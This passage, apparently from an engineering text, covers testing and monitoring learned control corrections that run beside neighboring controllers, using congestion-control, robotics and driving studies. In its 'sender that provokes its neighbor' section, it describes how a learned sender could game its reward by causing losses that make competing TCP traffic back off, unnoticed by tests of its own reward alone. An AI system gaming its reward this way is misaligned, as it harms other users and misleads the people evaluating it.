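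When the partner changed halfway through a game, a version of TALENTS without the sharing step scored lower in the second half. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a shorter account of the method, attributes this to a bias toward the original partner that later evidence couldn't overcome. In an online study with 119 people, teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either comparison agent. TALENTS was trained without human data, so this result is encouraging for handling unfamiliar neighbors.

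The score depended heavily on the number of strategies. In one kitchen it was 651 with one strategy, 620 with four, 866 with 11 and 649 with 16. An engineer who divides a neighbor's behavior too coarsely or too finely may therefore gain nothing from the extra input.

TALENTS also has a mathematical guarantee. It compares the algorithm's total prediction loss with that of the best sequence of strategies chosen in hindsight. Over T steps with N strategies and m periods of stable behavior, the excess is at most of the order of

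√(T·(m·ln N + m·ln(T/m))),

provided that α suits the number of changes. For a game of 2,400 steps, 11 strategies and one change of partner, this is about 0.09 per step, up to a constant factor. With 100 stable periods it is about 0.48, so the guarantee is much weaker for a neighbor that keeps changing.

The paper interprets the bound to mean that, with a new partner, the agent does no worse than the best response to the closest strategy from training. For a plant this may not be enough. Suppose training in the linear example covered neighbor gains of 0.6 and 0.9, and somebody then switches the neighbor off. The closest known gain is 0.6, so the correction adds 0.6x and the factor is 1.1. The deviation therefore grows even though the algorithm found the best available match. The bound also concerns action prediction, so it does not directly measure how well the plant runs. The paper limits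 the method to partners that behave like those in the training data.

### Choosing an input

A neighbor's actual output is usually the most useful thing to measure. An engineer may be able to put a position sensor on a valve or a current meter on a cable without asking the neighbor's operator for anything. A correction that uses this measurement to cancel the neighbor's command doesn't need to identify the neighbor's control law.

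But the measurement has to arrive in time. If the command reaches the correction one step late in the linear example, a deviation of 10 becomes −1, 6.1, −1.2 and 3.8 over the next four steps, compared with 5, 2.5, 1.25 and 0.6 when the measurement is immediate. The late signal makes the loop unstable when the neighbor's gain is above 0.75, whereas the nominal controller alone tolerates gains up to 1.5. The correction can still use a late command to estimate the neighbor's strategy, and then apply that estimate to the current deviation.

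When the neighbor's output can't be measured, the engineer has to ask the other operator for information. An operator who won't disclose a control program may still agree to share an on/off signal, a version number or notice of parameter changes. In the linear example, the on/off signal would be the most valuable because switching the neighbor off makes the corrected loop unstable. A version number can indicate that the neighbor was retuned, provided the operator records the retuning as a new version, but it doesn't describe the change. The correction can therefore use the number only if training included that version.

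Every additional input can also fail. The table shows the closed-loop factor when the correction in the linear example relies on a reported neighbor gain. For the case where the report is missing, the calculation assumes that the neighbor was on for half of the training steps and that the network was also trained without the report.

| Reported gain | Neighbor on (gain 0.6) | Neighbor off |
|---|---|---|
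| Correct | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Stuck at 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Stuck at 0 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Twice the true value | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Missing, and marked as missing | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If the report sticks at 0.6, the original problem returns, and a mistake in units can make the loop unstable even though the neighbor hasn't changed. A value marked as missing is much safer, because the network has learned a compromise between the neighbor being on and off. The designer should therefore attach a time stamp to the input, treat old values as missing, and leave the input out of some training runs. Those runs should include both states of the neighbor, because if the neighbor were always on, the network would again learn to add +0.6x.

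## Testing the correction against changed neighbors

A correction can fail beside a version of its neighbor that it did not train with, even if it receives good information about the neighbor or trained beside several other versions. An engineer can look for such failures before installation with a swap test. She runs the trained correction with the neighboring controller retuned, replaced, delayed or switched off, and compares each result with what the nominal controller achieves alone. Unlike the retraining check for residual policies, a swap test keeps the weights fixed, so it measures how a change would affect the installed system.

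### The procedure

1. List the neighbor variants. Include the original as a control, a weaker and a stronger tuning, another make or software version, the original with its commands arriving late, and no neighbor at all. If the number of neighbors can change, vary that too.
2. For every variant, run the nominal controller alone, then with the correction. With an adaptation module, do the corrected run twice, once with the latent frozen at its usual value beside the original neighbor and once with the latent free to adapt.
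3. Use the same starting states, sensor noise and disturbances in all runs for one variant. Include large disturbances, such as a sudden load, and switch the neighbor in the middle of some runs.
4. Besides the average reward, record the largest deviation, the time to recover, the worst run, and how well the neighbor still does its own job.
5. Report the gain from the correction separately for each variant.

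The linear plant from earlier provides an example of such a report. The cost is the training objective, which penalizes both deviation and effort, so lower is better. The gain is the nominal controller's cost minus the cost with the correction.

| Neighbor | Cost, nominal alone | Cost with correction | Gain from correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training (gain 0.6) | 4.5 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Stronger make (gain 0.9) | 5.4 | 1.1 | 4.2 |
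| Same gain, one step late | 7.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| Retuned (gain 0.2) | 4.9 | 5.6 | −0.7 |
| Off | 6.0 | grows without limit | none |

An engineer needs the nominal controller's column to interpret two of these rows correctly. When the neighbor acts one step late, the corrected system's cost more than doubles, but the nominal controller also does worse, and the correction still helps a great deal. When the neighbor's gain drops to 0.2, the corrected system's cost is 5.6 and the nominal controller's is 4.9, so the correction now does harm. Without the nominal column, she might blame the correction in the first case and, in the second, find 5.6 tolerable for a system that has lost most of its neighbor's help.

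Averages hide such problems. The mean gain over the four rows with finite costs is 2.8, even though one of the gains is negative. An average over time can also mislead. With the late neighbor, a sudden deviation of 10 grows to 11 in the corrected system and is still 6.1 one step later, while the nominal controller alone brings it to 5 and then −3.5. A plant with a safety stop at 10.5 would shut down with the correction, even though the correction lowers the average cost by more than half.

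### A network protocol trained against its own kind

The best-documented experiments of this type come from network congestion control. Computers that share a link each decide how fast to send. Packets that arrive faster than the link can carry them wait in the router's buffer, and the router drops packets when the buffer is full. Most traffic uses the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), whose classic variants speed up until a packet is lost and then cut their rate sharply. A sender detects the others' controllers only through delay and lost packets, so those controllers make up much of its environment.

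Sivaraman, Winstein and colleagues (2014), in *An Experimental Study of the Learnability of Congestion Control*, asked what happens when a designer gets those other controllers wrong. They used Remy, a program that searches for a table of rules. Each rule says how to change the sending rate for a given combination of four measurements, such as the recent spacing of acknowledgments. Remy simulates the rules on a set of training networks and refines them to maximize

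log(throughput) − δ · log(delay),

where δ sets how much low delay is worth. Most searches took about five days on a machine with 80 processor cores.

They designed two protocols for a link of about 10 Mbps. They trained the "TCP-naive" protocol only beside copies of itself, and the "TCP-aware" protocol beside a simulated TCP flow half the time. In the tests, two senders shared a 10 Mbps link with a round-trip time of 100 milliseconds and a buffer that could add up to 200 milliseconds of delay. A fair split would give each sender 5 Mbps.

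Against ordinary TCP, the naive protocol got less than its fair share of the link. The aware protocol got its fair share, with 36 percent more throughput and 37 percent less queueing delay than the naive one, and it also shortened the TCP flow's delay. But this preparation was a drawback when no TCP flow was present, because two naive senders had 55 percent less queueing delay than two aware ones and about the same throughput.

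Sivaraman and colleagues switched a TCP flow on after five seconds and off after ten. The aware protocol kept a longer queue than the naive one when it ran alone and a shorter queue while TCP was running. They conclude that awareness is more complicated than being more or less aggressive. So an engineer can't predict the result of a swap test from how aggressive a correction is.

In the same study, designing for different plants (here, link speeds) sacrificed much less performance than designing for different neighbors (the other senders). A protocol designed for a thousand-fold range of link speeds came within 3 percent of the throughput of one designed for a two-fold range, with 46 percent more queueing delay. A protocol trained with one or two senders caused long queues or repeated packet loss when 100 senders shared the link. One trained with up to 100 senders came close to ideal performance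 over most of that range but wasted capacity when few were active.

Controllers with different aims can also learn to coexist. Sivaraman and colleagues designed one protocol to favor throughput and another to favor low delay. When they trained the two separately, the low-delay sender had much longer delays on a shared link. Training them together gave that sender lower delay and higher throughput, but the other sender lost throughput, even in tests where it ran only alongside senders using its own protocol. An operator might not accept that loss to help someone else's controller.

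All of this work was done in simulation, on deliberately simple networks. The tests used a different simulator from the training, which makes it less likely that the results depend on quirks of one program. Sivaraman and colleagues point out that better search tools or real networks could change the results.

### A sender that provokes its neighbor

Training beside a neighbor can also teach a controller to exploit the neighbor's reactions. Jay, Rotman and colleagues introduced Aurora in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control* (2019). Aurora is a small neural network that raises or lowers a sender's rate according to recent delays and losses. They trained it on simulated links with no other traffic. They warn, though they did not observe it, that training beside TCP might have taught Aurora to cause occasional packet loss, because TCP would slow down and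 leave more of the link free.

Aurora's reward is 10 times the throughput in packets per second, minus 1,000 times the delay in seconds, minus 2,000 times the fraction of packets lost. Losing 1 percent of the packets lowers the reward by 20 points, and two more packets per second raise it by 20. The training links carried 100 to 500 packets per second, so on the slowest link, deliberately losing 1 percent of the packets would increase the reward if it made TCP give up more than 2 percent of the link's capacity and delay did not rise.

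A correction that causes losses that make a neighboring TCP flow slow down would provoke its neighbor's reactions as well as absorb them. Its own reward would be very high alongside TCP, so a test that records only this reward would miss the problem. Recording the neighbor's performance would reveal it. So would replacing TCP with a neighbor that doesn't slow down after losses, because the correction would keep causing losses without benefiting from them.

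### Orca and the controller underneath it

Most learned senders, including Aurora and the protocols from 2014, replace the classic controller, so results about them apply to corrections only by analogy. Orca has the form of a correction. It runs on top of Cubic, the standard TCP variant in Linux, which adjusts its congestion window (the amount of data that may be in transit) with every acknowledgment. At longer intervals, Orca's network multiplies the window by a factor, which is the same as adding a correction on a logarithmic scale, and Cubic continues from the new value. Cubic is therefore Orca's nominal controller, and it is also the most likely neighbor on a shared link.

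In *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*, Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025) compared Orca and three other learning-based schemes with Cubic and with BBRv3, a newer hand-designed controller. They ran 6,270 flows over 404 hours through emulated networks, with five repetitions of each experiment. In one set of tests, Orca and Cubic shared a 100 Mbps link with a round-trip time of 100 milliseconds. The buffer could hold 0.2, 1 or 4 times the data the link can carry in one round trip.

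| Buffer size | Cubic starts first | Orca starts first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Orca takes most of the link | Orca takes most of the link |
| 1 | The two settle on a fair split | Orca takes most of the link |
| 4 | Orca gets almost nothing | The shares swing toward and away from a fair split |

The same correction beside the same neighbor can thus take most of the bandwidth, share it, or get very little, depending on the buffer and on which flow started first. Mazilu and colleagues attribute this to Orca's reliance on the shortest round trip and the highest bandwidth it has measured. If Cubic has already filled the link and the buffer, Orca never measures the true values and keeps its sending rate low. A swap test should therefore also vary the order in which the controllers start.

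Two Cubic flows with equal round-trip times generally shared the link fairly, though they took a long time to do so with the largest buffer. With the middle buffer size, one of two Orca flows consistently got more than twice as much bandwidth as the other. Orca's designers had expected it to inherit fairness from Cubic. Liao, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fair and Efficient Learning-based Congestion Control*, suspect that the learned part undermines this by suppressing the packet losses that make Cubic flows converge. If they are right, Orca's correction keeps the nominal controller running but loses one of its useful properties.

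Orca's gain over Cubic also depended on the plant. When Mazilu and colleagues changed the bandwidth and the round-trip time every ten seconds, Cubic performed best of all six schemes, and Orca's rate collapsed after one large increase in the round-trip time. When they varied random packet loss between 0 and 5 percent instead of the round-trip time, Cubic sent far too slowly because it treats every loss as congestion, while Orca performed well. An engineer who tested only one of these conditions would have drawn the wrong general conclusion about the correction.

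The other learned schemes show how much a single test can miss. Sage learns from recordings of existing controllers, and its developers had shown it splitting a link fairly with Cubic in one setting. Mazilu and colleagues reproduced that result, but over a wider range of settings, Sage left most of the link to Cubic with the two larger buffers and took more than its share with the smallest.

To make Astraea fair, Liao and colleagues trained several flows together under one shared policy and rewarded equal shares. In the 2025 tests, Astraea shared the link almost equally with copies of itself within its training range. When it competed with Cubic at the largest buffer size and round-trip times above 60 milliseconds, it got almost no bandwidth, because it slows down when delay rises and Cubic keeps filling the buffer. Ordinary TCP had also displaced the TCP-naive protocol eleven years earlier.

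### Tuning beside the wrong neighbor

Mbrice and Liu (2026), in *Fair-Aurora*, tried to make Aurora share bandwidth more fairly by changing its reward. One version penalizes exceeding an estimated fair share. Another quadruples the penalty for packet loss, so that a 1 percent loss cancels the reward from eight packets per second of throughput. They chose the strength of each change by testing the new version against an ordinary Aurora sender. The two versions scored almost the same on Jain's fairness index, at 0.876 and 0.873. The index is 1 for equal shares and 0.5 when one of two senders gets everything.

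They then replaced the Aurora neighbor with Cubic. The table shows averages over 50 runs. "Harm" is the fraction of throughput that Cubic loses compared with running alone on the same link.

| Sender beside Cubic | Its throughput (Mbps) | Cubic's throughput (Mbps) | Ratio | Harm to Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Aurora | 3.03 | 0.32 | 9.5 | 0.24 |
| With fair-share penalty | 3.24 | 0.25 | 13.0 | 0.33 |
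| With costlier loss | 2.35 | 0.45 | 5.2 | 0.12 |

The fairness penalty made the imbalance worse, while the heavier penalty on packet loss nearly halved it. The fairness index from the earlier tests did not predict this difference. The index also doesn't show which sender gets more. Alongside another Aurora sender, the sender with the fairness penalty took the larger share, and the one with the heavier loss penalty took the smaller.

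The last column gives another reason to run the nominal controller alone. Cubic lost only about a quarter of its solo throughput on average, so Aurora took far less from it than the ratio of 9.5 suggests. Cubic would probably have left much of the link unused even without Aurora. The evidence is thin because it comes from a student course report with a simplified simulator and one training run per version, and the harm varied widely between runs. The change in ranking between the two neighbors is more informative than the exact numbers.

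### Searching for difficult conditions

A list of neighbor variants contains only the changes that somebody thought of. *CCLab* (Chen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) trains a reinforcement learning program to find difficult conditions for a given sender. The program sets the link's bandwidth between 1 and 96 Mbps at each step, and its reward rises as the sender uses less of the link. The search avoids trivial results by limiting how wildly the bandwidth can jump and by requiring queueing delay to be at least as high as under random conditions, since any sender can avoid delay by sending too little.

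Chen and colleagues compared each sender's worst result with its result under random bandwidth changes. Orca lost about 12 percentage points of link use between the two and Cubic lost 19, so they consider Orca more robust. Because Cubic is Orca's nominal controller, their data also let us compare Orca and Cubic directly on each bandwidth pattern. The table's patterns were difficult for different senders, including the TCP variants Vegas, Illinois and LP, and Canopy, a learned scheme built on Orca.

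| Pattern designed against | Link use, Cubic (%) | Link use, Orca (%) | Gain from Orca's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one (random) | 94.5 | 95.6 | +1.1 |
| Orca | 95.4 | 85.5 | −9.9 |
| Cubic | 86.8 | 85.5 | −1.3 |
| Vegas | 75.7 | 90.9 | +15.2 |
| Canopy | 76.7 | 90.1 | +13.4 |
| Illinois | 81.0 | 83.5 | +2.4 |
| LP | 87.1 | 93.4 | +6.3 |

The correction usually helps, sometimes a lot, but on the pattern designed against it, Cubic alone uses 10 percentage points more of the link than Orca. Orca's queueing delay was higher than Cubic's in all seven rows. Comparing each controller's worst case hides the 10-point loss because the two worst cases come from different patterns.

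Chen and colleagues then continued training Orca, using one of these difficult patterns about 20 percent of the time. Its link use on the pattern designed against it rose from 85.5 to 91.7 percent, still below Cubic's 95.4. On ordinary simulated patterns, its link use hardly changed, but its queueing delay rose from 14 to 21 milliseconds.

These tests changed the plant, not a neighboring controller. A bandwidth pattern can represent competing traffic, but it doesn't react to the sender, whereas a real competitor speeds up or backs off. A swap test therefore needs to run the neighbor's program live, because a recording of its commands would miss reactions that the correction may depend on. An engineer could use a similar search to find the neighbor's gains and delays, within the range its operator could plausibly set, that minimize the correction's improvement over the nominal controller.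 Chen and colleagues mention fairness as a possible target for later work, but didn't test competing flows.

### Exchanging the controller below

Network senders act side by side, but two papers from October 2026 tested what happens when the neighbor is a lower-level controller that carries out the learned part's commands. Both papers study complete learned policies or planners, so here too the results apply to corrections only by analogy.

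Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2026), in *Cross-Controller Transfer via In-Context Behavior Adaptation*, studied robot arms in which a learned policy outputs target positions or velocities and a faster controller turns them into motor torques. The same command can have different effects because a stiff controller pushes hard toward the target, while a compliant one yields on contact.

They tested two learned ways of wiping a surface, pressing firmly and tracing carefully, under many settings of this lower controller. With low stiffness, pressing succeeded in 80 to 90 percent of attempts and tracing in only 15 to 25 percent. With high stiffness, tracing succeeded in 75 to 85 percent, but pressing produced excessive contact forces. So if a policy learned to trace with a stiff controller, changing only the controller to a compliant one can lower its success rate by about 60 points.

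One repair is to translate the commands for the new controller. Ignoring damping, a controller's torque is its stiffness times the distance between the commanded and actual positions, so if the stiffness doubles, halving that distance gives the same torque. Yang and colleagues argue that this only reproduces the old motion, when the new controller may need a different one. With a compliant arm, a person can plug in a USB connector by pressing it against the port and searching sideways for the opening. With a stiff arm, the same movement jams the connector, so the person has to align it first. Rescaling a learned correction to compensate for a changed neighbor may have the same limit.

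Their remedy gives the policy a description of the new controller's type and gains, along with a record of commanded and achieved movements under that controller, which may come from a different task. A network condenses the record into a fixed set of numbers that the policy takes as input. They trained on data from several controllers, including recordings with translated commands. Across real-world experiments with six controller types, the method raised average success by 33 percentage points over a policy trained on the pooled data without this information. It succeeded in 50 percent of attempts on controller types absent from training, 35 points more than translated commands alone, and in 52 percent on unfamiliar gains. These success rates are still too low for practical use.

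The policy reads the record once, at the start of a task. If someone changes the neighboring controller halfway through, the policy keeps using the old information until the next task begins. A swap test that changes the neighbor only between runs would miss this.

*Plans Are Not Executions* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines planning software for driving that proposes many possible paths, predicts what would follow from each and picks the best. A separate controller then steers the car along the chosen path, and controllers may differ in how they follow it. The researchers kept the planner frozen and tested it with ten controller configurations not used in its training.

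Zhao and colleagues replaced the planned paths in the planner's input with predictions of the paths the car would actually take under the new controller, but the composite driving score improved by only 0.048. Even giving the planner the exact actual path, which a simulator can supply, helped little. They attribute this to the planner's training, in which it learned to treat its input as a plan that a controller will carry out imperfectly. It therefore applies the controller's effect to a path that already includes it. Leaving the plans unchanged and adding a small bounded adjustment to the planner's internal prediction worked better. A network computes this adjustment from pairs of planned and actual paths under the new controller.

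In the standard test setting, this raised the scores of three planners by 0.3 to 0.6 points, to between 88.7 and 89.3 on a scale where a human driver gets 94.8. Zhao and colleagues also report consistent gains with the ten unfamiliar controllers, particularly in difficult scenes. The failed repair is at least as informative for a swap test, because a more accurate description of the neighbor barely improved the decisions. An engineer therefore has to measure how well the plant runs, not just how accurately the correction, or a model attached to it, predicts the new neighbor.

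### What a passed swap test does not show

Passing tests with one set of variants is little evidence that a correction will work in settings beyond them. In the 2014 experiments, a protocol designed for a round-trip time of 150 milliseconds performed well between 50 and 250, so it would have passed tests at 50, 150 and 250, but its performance dropped sharply below 50. A correction may also work with a late neighbor and with a weak one, but fail when the neighbor is both late and weak.

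The number of trials limits what an engineer can conclude even about a variant she tested. If 20 attempts all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To lower that limit to 1 percent, she needs about 300 attempts without a failure for each variant. She still can't conclude anything about events that never occurred in the trials, such as an intervention by a protective controller that acts once in many thousand steps.

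A correction can pass every test and still depend on its neighbor. In the linear example, the correction appears to help even more with the stronger make and with the late neighbor than it did in training, but the system becomes unstable without the neighbor. An engineer who can't switch the neighbor off, even in a simulator, should treat that case as untested and not infer its result from the other tests. A correction that does nothing also passes every test, so the report should give the size of the gain, not only whether it was positive.

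Most swap tests last for minutes and use neighbors with fixed settings, so they can't show what happens when the neighbor also adapts, as in the earlier example of two adapting controllers whose gains slowly drifted apart. The correction can also cause people to change the neighbor's settings. If it supplies most of the control effort, the neighbor's operator may turn down the neighbor's gain to save energy.

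The test result also applies to only one copy of the correction. If it works well, the owner may install it in many places on the same plant, and each copy becomes a neighbor of the others. Orca shared the link fairly with Cubic in one of the settings above, but when two Orca flows shared it at the same buffer size, one got more than twice the other's share. The result may also no longer apply after the correction is retrained or the nominal controller is updated, because the installed system is then different from the one that passed.

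## Noticing a neighbor's change during operation

Once the correction is running, the other operator may retune or replace the neighboring controller at any time, perhaps without telling anyone and in a way that no swap test covered. To detect such a change, the correction's operator can monitor the tracking error, the size of the correction, the latent and the prediction error of a fixed model. She can also send small test signals into the plant and ask the other operator to announce changes.

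The table shows how four quantities change in the linear example when the neighbor's gain drops from 0.6 to 0 or 0.2. The adapting correction, described earlier, measures the effective plant factor and adjusts its output until the closed-loop factor is 0.5 again. Its columns show the values after it has finished adjusting.

| Quantity | Before | Neighbor off, fixed correction | Neighbor off, adapting correction | Gain 0.2, fixed correction | Gain 0.2, adapting correction |
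|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of x | 1.15 | grows without limit | 1.15 | 2.29 | 1.15 |
| Correction | +0.6x | +0.6x | 0 | +0.6x | +0.2x |
| Total command | −0.1x | −0.1x | −0.7x | −0.1x | −0.5x |
| Prediction error of a fixed model, apart from noise | 0 | 0.6x | 0.6x | 0.4x | 0.4x |

### Tracking error

The tracking error is the gap between the desired and the measured value, which is x in the example. With a fixed correction, this error reveals a neighbor's change only after the weakened loop has let deviations build up. How long that takes depends on the alarm limit, which operators often set by what the plant can tolerate. With a limit of 10, a typical deviation takes about 15 steps to reach the limit after the neighbor goes off. After the retuning to 0.2, x exceeds 10 in only about one step in 76,000, or about once every two hours at 10 steps per second.

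A tighter limit would react sooner but cause false alarms. If the limit were three times the old standard deviation, x would exceed it in one step out of 370 even when nothing is wrong, or every 37 seconds on average.

If the correction adapts, the tracking error shows the neighbor's change only while the correction is adjusting. If x is close to zero then, there may be nothing to notice. Afterward, x varies exactly as it did before, so no limit on x, however tight, can reveal the change.

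Control engineers sometimes hide a change from a controller on purpose. *A Data-driven Adaptive Controller Reconfiguration for Fault Mitigation* (Zakeri and Antsaklis, 2019) describes fault hiding, which places an extra block between a controller and a faulty plant so that the plant appears healthy to the controller. An adapting correction hides a neighbor's change in much the same way, although no one designed it to.

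In a flight experiment, a change in a neighboring controller showed up in the correction's gains instead of in tracking. Lee, Spencer and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Flight Testing of a Fault-Tolerant Adaptive Autopilot for Fixed-Wing Aircraft*, added an adaptive correction to a standard autopilot for small aircraft. They then multiplied the fixed gains of the autopilot's attitude controller, which controls how the aircraft tilts, by a factor between 0 and 1. At a factor of 0.5, the aircraft followed its path much worse without the correction, but as well as before with it. The correction's gains grew to make up for the autopilot's reduced gains. This happened both in simulation and in flights with a model airplane.

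The correction also restored tracking in a simulation where one aileron, a control surface on the wing, was stuck. Good tracking alone therefore couldn't show whether the aircraft was healthy, the autopilot was weakened or a control surface was jammed. Lee and colleagues weakened the nominal controller before each run, but a neighbor would change during operation, so their experiment doesn't show how quickly an operator could notice the change.

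### The size of the correction and the latent

The output of a fixed correction gives no information beyond the tracking error, because the same measurements always produce the same output. The output of an adapting correction is one of the best signals of a neighbor's change, but an operator has to watch for both increases and decreases. The correction grew in Lee and colleagues' experiment. In the linear example, it shrinks to zero when the neighbor goes off, because it had been canceling the neighbor's action, and the total command becomes seven times as large. An alarm triggered only by large corrections would miss the change in the linear example.

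The correction's raw size is also misleading because it rises and falls with the disturbances. Dividing the correction by the deviation x avoids this problem. In the example, the ratio goes from 0.6 to 0 whatever the disturbances. The ratio is meaningless when x is almost zero, so the operator should calculate it from many samples.

A latent reacts about as fast as its history allows, which is half a second in the walking robot described earlier. An engineer can record the range of latents during the swap tests and set an alarm for when the latent leaves that range or stays near its edge. The alarm may go off often, because a new load or surface also moves the latent. It may also miss a change in the neighbor that the module treats as an ordinary load, because the latent then stays within its normal range. Decoding the latent can narrow the possible causes of an alarm.

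### The prediction error of a fixed model

A fixed model of the effective plant can detect the change with either kind of correction. The engineer fits the model to data from normal operation, which in the example gives x′ = 0.6x + u, and then leaves it unchanged. If the model kept learning, it would absorb the new neighbor and its error would disappear. At each step, the program subtracts the prediction from what happened:

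r = x′ − (0.6x + u) = (0.6 − g)·x + w,

where g is the neighbor's current gain and w is the noise. While the gain is 0.6, r is pure noise. When the neighbor goes off, r also contains 0.6x.

To find this term, the program regresses r on x, meaning that it fits a straight line through the origin and looks at the slope. The true slope is δ = 0.6 − g. With noise of variance 1, the standard error of the estimated slope from n samples is 1/√(n·V), where V is the variance of x. A slope of δ is therefore three standard errors away from zero when

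n = 9 / (δ²·V).

Before the change, V is 1.33. If it stays at that value, the alarm takes about 19 samples after the neighbor turns off (δ = 0.6) and about 42 after the neighbor's gain falls to 0.2 (δ = 0.4). The alarm takes 675 samples if the gain falls only from 0.6 to 0.5.

With an adapting correction, V stays at 1.33 because the correction restores the loop. With a fixed correction, the deviations grow, which makes the slope easier to measure. The next table compares the two cases, using the average growth of x² for the fixed correction. The alarm takes longer in runs where x stays small at first.

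| Neighbor | Alarm threshold | Samples needed, adapting correction | Samples needed, fixed correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 3 standard errors | 19 | 6 |
| Off | 4 standard errors | 33 | 7 |
| Gain 0.2 | 3 standard errors | 42 | 15 |
| Gain 0.2 | 4 standard errors | 75 | 23 |

With the fixed correction and the neighbor off, a deviation grows by 10 percent per step. It is 1.8 times as large after 6 steps and would be 6.1 times as large after 19. Noise adds to this growth, so the typical deviation is about 3.8 when the alarm sounds, compared with 1.15 before the change. It reaches 10 about nine steps later. At 10 steps per second, that is less than a second, which is too short for a person to respond, so the reaction to the alarm, covered in the next section, has to be automatic.

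The higher threshold is usually worth the delay. With a threshold of three standard errors and separate windows of 19 samples, one window in 370 gives a false alarm, or one every 12 minutes at 10 steps per second. Four standard errors and windows of 33 samples reduce this to about one every 14 hours. Recalculating the slope at every step, which is necessary for a fast alarm, increases both rates.

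The length of the window also matters. Zakeri and Antsaklis monitor running totals of inputs and outputs, and they point out that after long use these totals become so large that a new fault barely changes them. They suggest resetting the totals periodically or using a moving window. In the linear example with the fixed correction, if the regression included a million samples from before the change, the alarm for a gain of 0.2 would take about 1,650 steps instead of 15.

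A change is detectable sooner if the neighbor was carrying a steady load. If the neighbor had been offsetting a constant load of −1 and stopped, the average of r would shift by −1, which equals three standard errors of the average after nine samples. The program should therefore also check the average of r.

### What the alarm leaves open

The alarm means that the effective plant has changed. The cause could be the plant itself or the neighbor, and the operator can't tell which without a log of the neighbor's command.

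The model's predictions can get worse even when neither the plant nor the neighboring controller has changed. The model may be accurate only in the states the plant visited when the engineer collected the data, and an update to the correction can take the plant into other states. *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) discusses the related difficulty that an identified model of a plant is valid only for a restricted range of controllers.

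The alarm also doesn't show whether the change is harmful. A stronger neighbor with a gain of 0.9 gives a slope of −0.3 and would eventually trigger the alarm, although the correction did better with that neighbor in the swap test. In this simple plant the sign of the slope helps, since a positive slope means the neighbor is braking less. A plant with many interacting quantities may have no such rule.

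Zakeri and Antsaklis's method gives up identifying what went wrong in order to detect faults quickly. It estimates two passivity indices, which describe roughly how much of the energy put into a system it absorbs, and reports a fault when either estimate falls below a threshold. In one simulation, a delay in the loop grew to half a second over five seconds, enough to make the loop unstable, but the method detected the fault and adjusted the controller in time. Because the estimates cover only the inputs that occurred, they can be higher than the true indices but never lower. The system may therefore look safer than it is, which matters for a quiet plant, where the inputs vary little.

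### Small test signals

In the linear example, noise keeps x moving, so the regression always has variation to fit. Many real plants sit almost still for long periods, and sensor errors then hide the small movements that would reveal a change. An operator can add a small known signal to the command to make the plant move. *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification* (2025) gives the example of lightly tapping the brakes, which exposes a fault hidden in normal driving. The paper shows that the commands a system happens to receive can fundamentally limit a passive monitor.

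Suppose the operator adds +1 or −1 at random to every command in the linear example. This doubles the variance of x, so the detection times of 19 and 42 samples fall to about 9 and 21. But deviations are about 40 percent larger, even when the neighbor never changes. *Active Fault Identification and Robust Control for Unknown Bounded Faults* (2025) warns that test inputs can interfere with both tracking and safety limits. Running the test only occasionally disturbs the system less but delays detection. With one short test per hour, an otherwise hidden change goes unnoticed for half an hour on average.

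In some systems, a change can be detected only with a test signal. *Online input design for discrimination of linear models using concave minimization* (2024) simulates a feedback-controlled system with five candidate models that differ only in a parameter between 2 and 2.04. Without a test signal, the models could not be reliably told apart. With a signal of limited energy, the method identified the correct model after 400 steps while the outputs stayed close to their targets.

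A stronger signal isn't always better. *Plug-and-play fault diagnosis and control-reconfiguration* (2014) examines large systems in which operators add and remove subsystems.

As *Plug-and-play fault diagnosis and control-reconfiguration* explains, model errors grow with the size of the command, so the alarm threshold has to rise with it. If the threshold rises faster than the effect of the fault, a larger command makes the fault harder to detect.

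Test signals in the correction's own command also can't separate the plant from the neighbor, for the reasons given earlier.

### Notice from the other operator

A notice from the neighbor's operator is the only signal that can arrive before the change, and it also gives the cause. Sending it takes little effort if it is automated. But people can announce only the changes they know about, and a neighbor may fail, switch itself to a backup mode or receive a supplier's update overnight. A technician who retunes it may also not know that a correction elsewhere depends on the old settings. The operator using the correction therefore still needs a monitor for unannounced changes, and can use announced changes to check that the monitor works.

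### Drift and bursts in quiet periods

Corrections that keep updating their own gains or weights based on error can also miss changes when the plant is quiet, because even badly wrong parameters produce almost no error when the signals are close to zero. Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, calls such an estimator "blind" to changes in the true parameters. When the plant starts moving again, a large error suddenly appears, which control engineers call a burst.

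In the linear example, suppose the neighbor switches off during an hour in which x stays at zero. The adapting correction still uses an effective plant factor of 0.6. If a load then pushes x to 10, the correction predicts that the next deviation will be 5, but the actual deviation is 11. The error of 6 is the size of the signal times the unnoticed change in the factor, 10 · 0.6. Tsakalis derives a worst-case bound of the same form, which depends on how far the parameters can move in total. The bound is no smaller for slower changes, because the estimator can be unable to detect a change for as long as it takes.

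Estimates can also drift when neither the plant nor the neighbor changes. Tsakalis proves that, without enough movement, an arbitrarily small disturbance can lead the estimate to a wrong value. Suppose that deviations in the example are around 0.01 and happen to coincide with a disturbance of −0.6x, never larger than 0.006. The effective factor then looks like zero, so the correction adjusts the total command to +0.5x. If the disturbance stops, the real closed-loop factor is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, and deviations grow by 10 percent per step until they are large enough for the correction to learn the right factor again. Deviations then shrink, and the cycle can start over in the next quiet period. Tsakalis's proof uses worst-case disturbances, so it shows that these bursts of growth can happen but not how often they do.

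Anderson's earlier *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985) shows that several well-known identification algorithms can produce bursts and suggests ways to avoid them. According to Espana and Praly (1993), Anderson attributes the bursts in systems with random disturbances to reference signals that don't keep the system moving enough. A common remedy is a dead zone, in which the algorithm stops updating while the error is small. According to Tsakalis, this helps when the plant is constant but no longer guarantees small peak errors when the plant's parameters change over time, as an effective plant's do when someone retunes a neighbor.

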